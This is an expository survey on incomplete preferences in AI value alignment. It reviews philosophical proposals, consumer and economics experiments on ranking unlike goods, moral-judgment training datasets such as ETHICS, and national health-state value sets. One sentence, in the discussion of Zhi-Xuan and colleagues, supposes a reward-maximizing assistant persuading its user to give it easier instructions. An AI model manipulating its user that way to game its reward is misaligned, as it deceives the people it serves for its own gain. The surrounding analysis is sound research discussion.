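In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not rely on a single objective that ranks all outcomes. His main evidence comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes containing different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy a certain set of plausible conditions, because together they imply a cycle. One of these conditions is that a perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than anyone in the other.

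Eckersley proposes leaving some of the comparisons in the cycle unranked and proves that at least two must be. Suppose three conditions require x to be at least as good as y, y to be at least as good as z, and z to be better than x. If we make only z and x incomparable, the first two comparisons still imply by transitivity that x is at least as good as z, so the pair is comparable.

He admits that the hardest problem is what a system should do when it reaches a gap in its ranking. It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better action, treat the options as equally good, or do research to settle the comparison. He considers none of these ideal. Treating the options as equal seems especially risky, because a buyer who treats the holiday as equal to both A and B must then treat A and B as equal too. Doing nothing also has consequences, for example when a medical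 system leaves a scarce drug unused.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use Thornley's and Petersen's replies to argue that rationality doesn't require completeness. They add that many decision theorists require only that a person's preferences could be extended to a coherent complete ranking, not that she already has one. They also argue that an AI system with a complete ranking may push people towards one outcome, such as a particular career, before they have formed a preference.

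Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose making a system's preferences complete only within a given context. An assistant that tries to maximize its total reward across all tasks has an incentive to persuade its user to give it easier instructions. They would instead let the assistant rank outcomes that involve the same sequence of contexts but leave outcomes with different sequences incomparable, like a buyer who could rank any two televisions or any two holidays but never a television against a holiday. The assistant would then have no reason to prefer easier instructions, but also no reason to avoid them. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems.

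### The hidden-weighting objection

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, accepts that a partial order represents conflicting values better than a single number, but argues that it only postpones resolving the conflict. To act, a system has to pick one of the undominated options, and Spizzirri says it can do this only by using an implicit weighting, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person. A weighting brings back the common measure that the partial order left out. A system that chooses arbitrarily can no longer be said to follow human values, and asking a person about every decision is impractical. One of his examples is a content moderation system that must balance free expression, user safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy.

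Any maximal option comes first in at least one linear extension, so an observer can always find a complete ranking that fits a single choice, but the system may not have used one. Suppose three televisions cost the same, and their scores for picture and sound are 10 and 0, 4 and 4, and 0 and 10. None dominates another, and a buyer might sensibly choose the one that scores 4 on both. No weighted average of the two scores would select it, because equal weights give averages of 5, 4 and 5, and any other weights raise the average of one of the extremes above 5.

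Arbitrary choice is also less worrying than Spizzirri suggests. A system that picks at random among A, C and H never picks B. If the buyer really has no preference among the other three, none of those picks goes against her values.

His objection is much stronger when a system makes the same kind of choice many times. If a moderation system leaves a post up whenever it cannot rank free expression against safety, over a million posts it gives expression priority, just as a larger weight would. Choosing at random avoids this bias but treats similar posts differently. The problem also grows with the number of values, because one option rarely dominates another when there are many, and a partial order based only on dominance would leave almost every decision to the tie-breaking rule. A system needs that rule less often if it also learns comparisons people make when neither option dominates, such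 as MacIver's low ranking of *The Tao of Pooh*.

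## Experiments on how people compare unlike goods

People can sometimes rank two options even when neither dominates the other, and experiments give some idea of how often. Since the 1980s, consumer researchers have studied how people choose between different kinds of products, such as a bicycle and a stereo. They usually asked participants to choose one, so a person who could not rank the two had no way to show it. More recently, economists have let people leave pairs unranked or pay to postpone a decision. Most of these later experiments used gambles for small sums of money, and such gambles are much more alike than a bicycle and a stereo.

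### Finding a shared attribute

Johnson (1984), in *Consumer Choice Strategies for Comparing Noncomparable Alternatives*, asked how people compare a television with a Hawaiian vacation when attributes such as screen size apply to only one of them. He defined comparability as how far the same attributes describe both alternatives. Two products can therefore be "noncomparable" in Johnson's sense without being incomparable in the sense of a partial order, since everybody may rank them immediately.

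Johnson thought that people deal with such pairs in two ways. One is to look for a more abstract attribute that both products have. A television and a stereo have few concrete attributes in common, but both provide entertainment and some status. A refrigerator doesn't provide entertainment, but all three can be compared by how necessary they are. Once people have found a shared attribute, they have to work out how each product does on it, for example how much entertainment a 25-inch colour picture provides.

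The other strategy is to combine each product's attributes into an overall evaluation and compare the two evaluations. Economists usually assume something like this when they assign a utility to every option. The strategy works for any pair of products, but the person has to weigh attributes against each other to evaluate even a single product.

Moving to abstract attributes ensures that the same attributes apply to both options, but this is only one of the three conditions that let the television buyer rank A above B. In Johnson's example, the television is more entertaining but the stereo confers more status, so neither option dominates even then. The strategy settles a choice most easily when one abstract attribute matters far more than the others, as necessity might to someone without a refrigerator.

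### Thinking aloud about a bicycle and a stereo

Johnson expected that as products became less alike, people would compare them on more abstract attributes and, because abstraction takes effort, also rely more on overall evaluations. If people instead switched entirely to overall evaluations as soon as the categories differed, they would compare a stereo with a television just as abstractly as a stereo with a washing machine.

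To sort the products, he had five people rate the similarity of twelve household durables. Eight fell into three clusters: transport, home entertainment and domestic appliances. He then used pairs from the same category, such as two stereos, pairs from similar categories, such as a stereo and a television, and pairs from dissimilar categories, such as a stereo and a bicycle.

In Johnson's first experiment, eleven University of Chicago students read 22 short scenarios about other people. In one, Susan has enough birthday money for either a bicycle or a stereo. She already knows which bicycle and stereo she would buy, and has to decide between them. The students said aloud how they thought she would decide. Johnson used other people's choices so that the students could not simply recall a decision of their own.

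Two judges who did not know his hypotheses recorded which attributes the students mentioned and whether they compared the products on them. Separate raters scored each attribute from 0 (very concrete) to 10 (very abstract).

In the second experiment, twelve students chose for themselves between hypothetical products. A screen showed each product's price and three concrete attributes, while a camera tracked the students' eyes. When both products came from one category, Johnson made sure that neither was better on every attribute.

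| Products | Average abstractness, other people's choices | Average abstractness, own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | 4.33 | 2.25 |
| Similar categories | 5.95 | 5.88 |
| Dissimilar categories | 7.11 | 7.25 |

The scores rose at each step in both experiments. In the first experiment, the students compared dissimilar products on necessity 19 times, far more often than on anything else. Necessity is abstract, but it is narrower than an overall evaluation, since a person can prefer the less necessary of two things.

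Eye movements suggested that students also evaluated products as a whole more often when the products were less comparable. A student who looks back and forth between the same attribute of two products is probably comparing them on it, while one who looks at several attributes of a single product may be evaluating that product as a whole. The second pattern was significantly more common with less comparable products for eight of the eleven students with usable recordings. This evidence is weaker than the spoken comparisons because some students produced only two usable sequences for a type of pair. Johnson also warned that people might look at several attributes of one product to judge it on a single abstract attribute.

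Price was the one concrete attribute that every pair shared, but in the second experiment the students used it only slightly more often for dissimilar products (41 per cent of comparisons) than for products from the same category (38 per cent). In the first experiment, price's share was highest for products from similar categories, largely because some of those pairs, such as a car and a bicycle, differed greatly in price. The students' knowledge of the products had no detectable effect on how abstract their comparisons were.

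Across both experiments, people made fewer explicit comparisons to reach answers about dissimilar products (0.8 per pair) than about products from the same category (1.3 per pair). Johnson suggested that overall evaluations may mean little outside a category. If Budweiser is a good beer and Coke is a very good soft drink, it does not follow that Coke is better than Budweiser. This is close to Geach's view that things are good or bad as members of a kind.

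Only 23 students took part in the two experiments, and they considered a small range of household goods. In the second experiment, they rated the strength of each preference from slight to strong, so they could not report having no preference. The results are good evidence of how people reach an answer when they need one, but much weaker evidence of whether the students had ranked the products before Johnson asked.

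### Similar goods can be harder to choose between

In *Comparability and Comparison Levels Used in Choices among Consumer Products*, Corfman (1991) used an interactive survey in which people chose among durable goods and reported the criteria they had used. They had more difficulty when the items were more comparable, although we might expect the opposite. They also tended to use abstract criteria even when they could easily have compared the items on concrete ones.

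The second result differs from Johnson's finding that people compared products from the same category in fairly concrete terms. One possible reason is that people use the attributes in front of them and think more abstractly when they have to supply their own. In Johnson's data, the average abstractness for same-category products was 4.33 when students received no product details and 2.25 when a screen showed them concrete attributes.

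There are also plausible reasons why similar goods are harder to compare. Two televisions in a shop are often about equally good value, and a small difference is hard to judge even for someone with a complete ranking. Unlike goods often meet different needs, and one need may be much more urgent. Someone whose refrigerator has just broken can choose a new one over a television without weighing freezer space against screen size.

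Corfman's result counts against the idea that unlike goods are generally harder to rank. But it does not show that people have complete rankings of unlike goods, because difficulty and incomparability are different. An experimenter would have to improve one option slightly and ask again to tell them apart.

How people compare unlike goods also depends on whether they are comparing categories or particular products. Johnson (1988), in *Comparability and Hierarchical Processing in Multialternative Choice*, extended the research from pairs to choices among more than two alternatives. In a hierarchical process, a person picks a broad category first and then narrows it down. Johnson (1989), in *The Differential Processing of Product Category and Noncomparable Choice Alternatives*, compared choices between single products from different categories with choices between whole categories. The results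 supported the prediction that people work from the top down when choosing between categories, but build up a comparison from the details when choosing between single products.

Asking someone whether she would rather buy a television or take a holiday may be different from asking whether television A is better than holiday H. She could choose a holiday because she needs rest more than entertainment, then learn that holiday H is beside a motorway and prefer television A. A researcher who uses her answer about categories to predict her choice between particular options could easily be wrong.

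### Attributes that are hard to judge alone

The psychologist Christopher Hsee found that people can reverse their ranking of two things depending on whether they see them together. An experiment he published in 1996 involved two used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered an average of $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller one. People who saw only one offered an average of $20 if it was the larger dictionary and $24 if it was the smaller one.

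Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate in isolation. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. The number of entries becomes useful when people can compare it with another dictionary's.

Nowlis and Simonson (1997), in *Attribute-task compatibility as a determinant of consumer preference reversals*, report that attributes that are easy to compare precisely, such as price, tend to matter more when people compare brands directly than when they rate each brand separately. Brand names, which are harder to compare but mean more on their own, tend to matter more in separate ratings.

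This complicates Johnson's strategy of forming an overall evaluation of each product. A buyer who doesn't know how much better a picture score of 8 out of 10 looks than a 6 can still use the scores to compare two televisions, but an 8 may mean little to her when the alternative is a holiday. She might then give picture quality less weight when comparing a television with a holiday than when comparing two televisions. Her choices could be inconsistent even if she answered every question carefully, and the same problem can arise when annotators compare answers to different prompts.

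Experience can reduce the problem. If the buyer had watched both televisions for a week, she would know what the scores meant and could judge either television on its own. But she still would not know how many points of picture quality are worth a week by the sea.

### A common value signal in the brain

If people choose between unlike goods by comparing overall values, some part of the brain might represent those values on a common scale. Vikram Chib and colleagues tested this in 2009 by scanning people's brains while they made real purchasing decisions about food, other consumer goods and gambles for money. Activity in one area of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, correlated with how much people valued goods of all three types.

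In 2011, Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher asked hungry and thirsty people to make risky choices for money, food and water, and estimated how much each reward was worth to them. Some brain areas mainly tracked the value of food and others mainly that of money. They also found activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex that represented the values of food and money on a common scale, which could be used to choose between them.

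These results weaken the argument that people cannot compare unlike goods because the brain processes them entirely separately. They do not show that people have complete rankings, because the researchers compared brain activity with numerical values estimated from choices or purchasing decisions. A person who could not rank a snack against a gamble would still have had to respond, and the estimate would have included that response.

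A signal can also correlate with value without every item having an exact value. Suppose the buyer values a good television at between $450 and $600 and a broken one at between $0 and $20. A signal that varied anywhere within those ranges would be much stronger for the good television and would correlate well with value over many decisions. It still would not determine how the good television compares with a holiday she values at $520.

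The brain could also construct the signal for the decision. If the buyer has to choose today, she may form a value for the holiday that she did not have yesterday and would form differently tomorrow. Scans of people who were free to leave pairs unranked would be more informative. But if the signal favoured the holiday in a pair the buyer left unranked, we would still have to decide whether that counted as her preference.

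### Paying to postpone

In *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, Danan (2005) explains why ordinary choices cannot show whether a person's preferences are complete. If they are complete, choosing x over y shows that she considers x at least as good as y. If they may be incomplete, she could instead have chosen x because she had to choose something. An experimenter who wants to detect a missing ranking therefore has to offer a response besides choosing x or y.

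Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, let people pay a small amount to postpone a decision. As Cettolin and Riedl (2015) describe the experiment in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, participants chose between gambles and certain sums of money, and some paid to delay the choice until a later session. Someone who is indifferent between a gamble and €10 has no obvious reason to pay for a delay, since she would be equally satisfied with either one now. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete". They also found that people were still generally averse to risk when the analysis allowed for this incompleteness.

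Someone with a complete ranking today may also pay a little to wait, because she expects her ranking to change and wants to keep both options open. Cettolin and Riedl point out that the experiment reveals incomplete preferences only if we assume that they are linked to this taste for flexibility. The payment rules out a simple tie between the options, but not the possibility that she expects to know more about her own tastes next week.

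*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes a different way to use a second decision. Participants start with a sum of money and may choose one or more items from each menu. At the end, the experimenter draws one menu at random and reminds them what they chose from it. If they chose everything on the menu, they receive one of its items at random. If they chose only some items, they decide again, and they lose part of their money if they now pick an item they left out the first time.

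The penalty discourages people from ruling out options carelessly, and the random award discourages them from calling all the options equally good when they care which one they receive. Someone who doesn't care can say so without losing any money.

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) tested how stable such choices are by showing 308 people fifteen menus of gambles, five times each. Participants could defer a choice at a positive expected cost. More people behaved like utility maximizers in the last round than in the first. Some apparent gaps and inconsistencies may therefore disappear as people become familiar with the options, which fits the idea that further thought can resolve some incomplete preferences.

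### Repeated answers of "indifferent"

Cettolin and Riedl looked for incompleteness with a version of the small-improvement test. Participants could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns, each containing 100 red and black balls. They knew the mixture in urn A but not in urn B. A colleague with no other role in the experiment had filled and sealed urn B, so the experimenters did not know its contents either. Because participants chose the winning colour themselves, they had no reason to suspect that urn B was rigged against them.

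Participants made 21 choices. In the first, all the balls in urn A were red, and in each later choice five more red balls were replaced with black ones, until no red balls were left. Each time, participants could choose urn A, choose urn B or state that they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device chose for them. The experimenters later drew one of the 21 choices at random and paid participants according to it.

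Suppose a participant estimates that urn B contains exactly 45 winning balls. She should prefer urn A when it has 50 or more, prefer urn B when urn A has 40 or fewer, and be indifferent only when urn A has 45. Now suppose she can say only that urn B has between 30 and 60 winning balls. When urn A has 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55, it is better than urn B for some numbers in that range and worse for others. She may then answer "indifferent" all five times, but these cannot all be ties, because five extra winning balls would break a tie.

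About half of the participants gave that answer more than once. Cettolin and Riedl checked several explanations other than incomplete preferences. Mistakes or a failure to notice a difference of five balls seemed unlikely, because other participants hardly ever said "indifferent" more than once when they compared gambles at known odds with a certain payment. The pattern also persisted when the experimenters raised the prize for urn B. They measured how people distort probabilities separately, with 33 lotteries, and that did not explain the pattern either.

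A preference for randomizing was harder to exclude, because anyone who said "indifferent" got a random choice between the urns. Some people might prefer this to choosing an urn themselves, as an investor might prefer to hold a little of two assets. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added an experiment to separate this motive from incompleteness. Among participants whose earlier answers had been hard to reconcile with complete preferences, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they liked randomizing, and the rest behaved in ways that fitted both explanations.

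If half of all participants show the pattern and incompleteness best describes half of those, then it is the clearest explanation for about a quarter of all participants. The share with incomplete preferences could be higher, because a participant who cannot rank the urns may still pick one, and some of the ambiguous cases may also reflect incompleteness.

### "I don't know how I rank them"

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people say directly that they could not rank two options. Participants compared gambles that depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 if the word was a verb and $14 if it was not. Participants could rank the first gamble higher, rank the second higher, rank them exactly the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. These four answers correspond closely to the four relations in a partial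 order.

Nielsen and Rigotti had to find a way to give people a reason to answer honestly. They used each person's answers to predict which of two other gambles she would prefer, and paid her with the predicted one. The prediction used her preferences and ties but left out any pair she said she could not rank, so she had a reason to withhold answers that might make the prediction wrong. They did not pay her with one of the gambles she had failed to rank, because that would have required a rule for choosing it, and she might have liked or disliked the rule.

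One version of the prediction method estimated each person's aversion to risk with a formula that assumes a complete ranking. Another used dominance, so participants received a gamble only where their preference was clear. The two versions produced nearly the same results. However, participants knew little about either version, and the experimenters do not claim that honesty was the best strategy for everyone regardless of what they believed about the method.

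The main sample contained 639 people, each of whom answered 50 such questions.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| People who said "I don't know" at least once | 39 per cent |
| Comparisons with that answer, all participants | about 3 per cent |
| Comparisons with that answer, people who ever used it | about 7 per cent |
| Most unranked pairs for one person | 17 of 50 |
| Comparisons that people called ties | about 5 per cent |

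If everyone had had the same 3 per cent chance of saying "I don't know" on each question, nearly four fifths of them would have said it at least once in 50 questions. Only 39 per cent did, so the answer was concentrated among certain people. Most of those who never said it reported that they had always preferred one gamble to the other.

Several results suggest that participants did not just use "I don't know" to mean "the same". When they compared a gamble with itself, almost all called it a tie. They took longest to respond when they answered "I don't know", and they gave that answer more often about gambles that were relatively far apart. Of those who used it, 75 per cent later explained that they had not known which gamble they preferred, and 17 per cent that they had not known how to compare them.

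Nielsen and Rigotti also asked whether people lacked a ranking because they were unsure about the word of the day or about how much risk they wanted to take. Of the participants who were uncertain about the chance of a verb, 43 per cent left at least one pair unranked, compared with 36 per cent of those who were certain. When the experimenters told another group that the probability was one third or one half, the same share of people left something unranked. Nielsen and Rigotti concluded that imprecise tastes mattered more than imprecise beliefs.

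This is hard to reconcile with the urn experiments, where repeated "indifferent" answers almost disappeared when people compared known odds with a certain payment. The format may explain some of the difference. The urn experiments listed the choices in order and changed only the odds, so participants could settle on a cutoff and keep to it. Nielsen and Rigotti presented gambles in random order and varied both payoffs, so participants often had to weigh a higher payment for a verb against a higher payment for any other word.

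The figure of 3 per cent is specific to the gambles used. The experimenters chose many of them because they expected people to find them difficult, but also included some that almost anyone could rank. The options were also simple, each consisting of two sums of money. In a treatment with more complex and ambiguous options, 76 per cent of people left at least one pair unranked. Corfman's finding about similar products is a reason not to assume that televisions and holidays would produce more gaps in people's rankings than simple gambles do.

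### The same questions without the fourth answer

Nielsen and Rigotti also had every participant compare the same gambles under a forced choice, with no option to report a tie or say "I don't know", and told them to pick the answer that seemed to fit best if they were unsure. Violations of transitivity were far more common than when people could decline to choose, and ties and missing rankings accounted for about a third of these violations.

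Ninety-five per cent of participants also contradicted at least one preference they had stated freely. They ranked one gamble above another when they could have declined to rank the pair, but picked the lower-ranked one when they had to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti call this indirectly revealed incompleteness. Including the people who openly left a pair unranked, 98 per cent of participants showed incompleteness.

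It is easy to read too much into that figure, because someone with a complete ranking who accidentally reversed her answer on only 6 per cent of pairs would have about a 95 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 50 pairs. More persuasive evidence is that participants reversed themselves most often on the questions where other participants most often said "I don't know". But a question could also produce both responses because the gambles are almost equally good and small errors can change the answer.

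A study of investment choices indicates how inconsistent people's choices are when they cannot decline to choose. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who repeatedly divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid out in a different situation. Participants knew that the second situation had a probability of one third, but not how the remaining two thirds was divided between the other two.

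Only 20 participants, or 13 per cent, made choices that exactly fitted a continuous utility function in which more money is always better. For the others, Dembo and colleagues calculated how much every budget would have to shrink to remove the contradictions in their choices. For more than two thirds, a reduction of less than 10 per cent was enough. Most people therefore behaved roughly as if they had a complete ranking.

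People chose about as consistently when the probabilities were unknown as they did in a similar experiment where the probabilities were known. This fits Nielsen and Rigotti's finding that uncertainty about the odds was not the main problem, although inconsistency and incompleteness are different measures. The method cannot identify a person who lacked a ranking but happened to choose consistently.

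### Choosing without having a ranking

Johnson's students could choose between a stereo and a bicycle, and Nielsen and Rigotti's participants could choose between every pair of gambles when they had to. But being able to choose is not the same as having a ranking. Many of Nielsen and Rigotti's participants chose between gambles that they had declined to rank in another part of the experiment. It is less certain what they lacked when they declined, because several other explanations could account for similar answers.

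Participants with complete rankings might have said "I don't know" to avoid the time and effort of working out their preferences. The slow response times are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, since people who wanted to save time could have given that answer at once. But someone might think hard for a while and then give up just before reaching a preference. Avoiding effort can also hide gaps in a person's ranking, because clicking on either gamble may be easier than deciding whether one has a preference.

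Another possibility is that people have a definite ranking but perceive it imprecisely. Mezzadri and Woodford, in *Sources of Imprecision*, asked people which of two sequences of numbers had the larger sum. This question has a correct answer, yet people made mistakes. They were most accurate when the experimenters paired numbers of similar size, even though the sums did not depend on the pairing. People seem to have compared the sequences one pair at a time instead of adding up each sequence.

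Something similar could happen with products. A buyer may compare two televisions accurately because they share the same attributes, but struggle to compare a television with a holiday because they don't. Her difficulty would not prove that no ranking exists, just as difficulty with two sums does not prove that neither is larger. The analogy is imperfect because arithmetic determines which sum is larger, but there may be no comparable rule for how much picture quality is worth a week away.

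Imprecise perception and incomplete preferences can also be hard to separate in repeated choices. Someone who picks the holiday 60 times in 100 may have a slight preference for it and choose with some noise, or she may have no preference until she has to choose. Qiu (2019), in *Indecisiveness*, models the second possibility, in which people with incomplete preferences try to complete them when they choose, and suggests that this process could explain the probabilities in models of random choice.

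When declining to choose leads to a coin toss, participants may decline because they like randomizing rather than because they cannot compare the options. In standard expected utility theory, an even chance of two gambles is never strictly better than both of them. Adeney notes in *Motivating Mixtures* that people in experiments often choose such mixtures anyway, and that earlier experiments could not distinguish between the main explanations. Nielsen and Rigotti avoid a direct coin toss by leaving unranked pairs out of their predictions. Their participants may still have had other reasons for not answering, such as a wish to keep their preferences private or doubts about how the experimenters would use them.

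These explanations predict different behavior. If the television buyer is merely avoiding effort, a reward for thinking longer should help her decide. If she values the two options almost equally and judges the difference imprecisely, a modest discount on the television should make her choose it much more often. If she likes randomizing, she should accept a coin toss but have less interest in postponing the choice. If she has had time to think, a noticeable discount and the offer of a coin toss, and still cannot rank the television against the holiday, the most plausible explanation is a real gap in her preferences.

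## Training data from common-sense judgements and measurements

A person can reveal a real gap in her preferences only if she is allowed to leave a pair of options unranked. The people who build training data for AI systems choose which pairs to ask about, which answers to allow and which answers to keep, so they decide which gaps a learner will see. Some rely on common sense, asking which of two situations is better and keeping the pairs on which most people immediately agree. Others rank outcomes by measured quantities, such as years of life or sums of money.

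### Ranking written scenarios

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples that tests whether language models can predict ordinary moral judgments. One part draws on utilitarianism, the theory that well-being is the only thing that matters in itself. It contains about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios, and the two scenarios in each pair are ranked by how pleasant they are for the person in them.

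Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid tasks, wrote the scenarios and ranked them from the viewpoint of a typical American. In one pair, someone bites into a sweet-looking apple that turns out to be sour, or into a capsule of laundry detergent. In another, a mother insists that her child text her during a first date, or insists on coming along. For some pairs, the researchers required both scenarios to start with the same sentence, which held part of the situation equal and made the two easier to compare.

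Seven other workers then ranked each pair again, and the researchers kept the pair only if at least four of the seven agreed with the original order. A pair so evenly matched that every worker chose at random would still pass half the time. There were probably few such pairs, since the researchers wanted clear cases instead of dilemmas.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained language models to score each scenario separately, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The best model ordered 81.9 per cent of the test pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and 67.4 per cent of a harder set that the researchers had selected because smaller models did badly on it.

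The scores also rank scenarios that nobody had compared, sometimes absurdly. One model gave winning $100,000 a score of 15.2 and winning $101,000 a score of 14.9. It scored seeing one starving child at −10.9 and seeing lots of starving people at −7.8. A rule comparing the amounts of money would have ranked the two prizes correctly. The model also gave a score to a meaningless string of letters, because it had no way to reject an input.

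In a separate test, Hendrycks and colleagues collected about a thousand stories that had split the users of an online forum almost evenly on whether the storyteller had done wrong. They checked whether models trained on clear cases were less certain about these stories than about clear ones. The models were poor at this. Given one story of each kind, the best model was less certain about the contentious one 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

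### Ranking videos

*How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, 2022) extended this approach to 26,670 short videos from Reddit and Instagram, which people watched without sound. Each comparison used two separate videos. The researchers noted that one can write two versions of a text scenario that differ in a single detail, but they had no practical way to do this with video.

Random pairs of videos would often have been too easy, since most people prefer a joyful video to a frightening one. The researchers therefore chose many pairs for which viewers reported very different emotions but existing models predicted similar ones. They also added some random pairs and some pairs that evoked similar emotions.

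Workers mainly predicted which video other workers would find more pleasant, and used their own view if they were unsure. They could prefer either video strongly or slightly, but could skip only one pair in each batch of fifteen. A worker who could not rank three pairs in a batch therefore had to make up at least two answers.

Nine workers judged each pair that reached the final stage, and Mazeika and colleagues kept the pair only if at least eight agreed. This is much stricter than the ETHICS filter. If all nine had picked between the two options at random, a pair would have passed about 4 per cent of the time.

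Near-unanimity also makes cycles less likely. Even if every worker has a transitive ranking, majority votes can put one video above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first, because a different majority can support each comparison. Each worker must disagree with at least one step of such a cycle, so if the same nine workers judged every pair and at most one dissented each time, a cycle would need at least nine videos. This is only a rough guide to the real data, since different workers may have judged different pairs.

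The best model ranked 86.7 per cent of the test pairs correctly, but put only 44.6 per cent of lists of three or four videos entirely in the right order. The lists must have contained harder comparisons than average, because a model that was right on 86.7 per cent of neighbouring pairs would get at least 60 per cent of four-video lists right, however its errors were distributed. Neither figure measures how well the model would rank the pairs that the filter removed.

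### Later tests

These accuracies come from models of 2020 and 2022, so they don't show what current models can do. More recent tests often involve conflicts between values instead of clear differences in pleasantness. Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, gave 15 language models utilitarian dilemmas and found that the models' preferences were consistent but differed from those of ordinary people and from established moral theories. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) uses six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, which can conflict.

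Other researchers ask for scores. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) uses a prompt that asks for a whole number from −10 to +10 for how a film scene makes the viewer feel. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 averaged 85 out of 100 on utilitarian criteria, while people averaged about 74. Scores like these cannot record that two options are incomparable.

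Better accuracy would not settle whose judgments a model should learn. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system is ethical, and that researchers should state whose values they are testing. The objection to the word "ethical" is reasonable, but tests like ETHICS can still check whether a model predicts what a particular group of people would say.

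### Health states

Health economists face a similar problem with measured outcomes when they decide which treatments to pay for, because they need to compare a treatment that reduces pain with one that helps people walk. Many use the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire that describes health by five attributes: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each attribute has five levels, from no problems to extreme problems or being unable to do something.

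The questionnaire can describe 5⁵ = 3,125 health states, which form 3,125 × 3,124 / 2 = 4,881,250 pairs. Everyone can agree that less pain is better, other things equal, so dominance ranks some of these pairs without more interviews. On one attribute, there are 15 ordered pairs of levels in which the first is at least as good as the second. The levels match in five of these, and the first is better in the other ten. Across five attributes, there are therefore 15⁵ = 759,375 ordered pairs of states in which the first is at least as good as the second on every attribute. The two states are identical in 3,125 of these, so dominance ranks the remaining 756,250 pairs, or about 15 per cent of the total.

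This is more than twice the one in sixteen that the formula for five independent attributes predicts. The formula assumes that ties never occur, but with only five levels per attribute, two states often match on an attribute, and a matching attribute cannot conflict with the others. Coarse descriptions therefore make more pairs comparable, partly by ignoring differences that patients might care about.

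Dominance still leaves 4,125,000 pairs unranked. It cannot tell us, for example, whether extreme pain is worse than being unable to walk.

### Trading years of life

Economists fill these gaps with time trade-off interviews. An interviewer asks someone to imagine living for ten years in a certain health state and then dying, and offers a shorter life in full health instead. The interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the person finds the two about equally good. If that length is seven years, the state has a value of 7/10 = 0.7, on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0.

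For states that seem worse than being dead, the interviewer adds ten years of full health before the ten years in the state. If a respondent would be equally satisfied with only eight years of full health, the state's value is (8 − 10)/10 = −0.2.

The calculation assumes that a year in the state is worth the same share of a healthy year however long the state lasts, but people's preferences may not fit this assumption. A parent who wants to see her children grow up might refuse to trade ten years in the state for any shorter healthy life, yet happily trade thirty years in it for twenty-five healthy ones.

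Nobody could ask about all 3,125 states. In a standard study, about a thousand people each value ten states, and together they cover 86. Researchers then use regression, a statistical method for finding the numbers that best fit a set of answers, to extend the values to the rest. A common model is

value = 1 − (the sum of one deduction for each attribute)

The deduction is zero for no problems, so each of the five attributes needs four numbers, one for each worse level, and twenty numbers are enough to value every state. In the English value set that Devlin and colleagues published in 2018, the deduction is 0.058 for slight problems with walking and 0.084 for moderate pain, so a state with both and no other problems has a value of 0.858.

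Every state then has a number, so the value set ranks all the remaining pairs, apart from any that tie. But respondents may have been unable to compare some of the options. Suppose someone is sure that ten years in a state are better than six healthy years and worse than eight, but cannot rank them against seven. The interview still produces a single figure, and the regression treats it as exact.

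### National value sets

Countries conduct their own interviews and reach different values. The table compares the English deductions with those Shiroiwa and colleagues reported for Japan in 2016.

| Problem | England | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Unable to walk about | 0.274 | 0.243 |
| Unable to wash or dress | 0.203 | 0.160 |
| Unable to do usual activities | 0.184 | 0.175 |
| Extreme pain or discomfort | 0.335 | 0.191 |
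| Extreme anxiety or depression | 0.289 | 0.196 |
| Extra deduction for any problem | none | 0.061 |
| Value of the worst state | −0.285 | −0.025 |

Being unable to walk, with no other problems, has a value of 0.726 in England and 0.696 in Japan. Extreme pain, with no other problems, has a value of 0.665 in England and 0.748 in Japan. Extreme pain is therefore worse than being unable to walk under the English values but better under the Japanese values. Both value sets are consistent with dominance, which does not rank these two conditions.

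The size of the values also affects how much a cure counts. Curing someone in the worst state adds 1.285 healthy years for each year of benefit under the English values, but only 1.025 under the Japanese ones. In the American value set that Pickard and colleagues published in 2019, the worst state has a value of −0.573, so the same cure would add 1.573.

These differences may reflect what people in each country care about, but also how well the interviews went. A value set can give every health state a precise number even when the answers behind it are unreliable. NICE, which advises the health service in England on what treatments to fund, decided not to recommend the 2018 value set because of concerns about the quality of the interview data.

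### When comparisons yield a scale

The time trade-off measures health in years, a unit we already have. The theory of conjoint measurement explains when people's rankings can be used to construct a scale without an existing unit. Gérard Debreu proved a version of its main result in 1960, and Duncan Luce and John Tukey published another in 1964.

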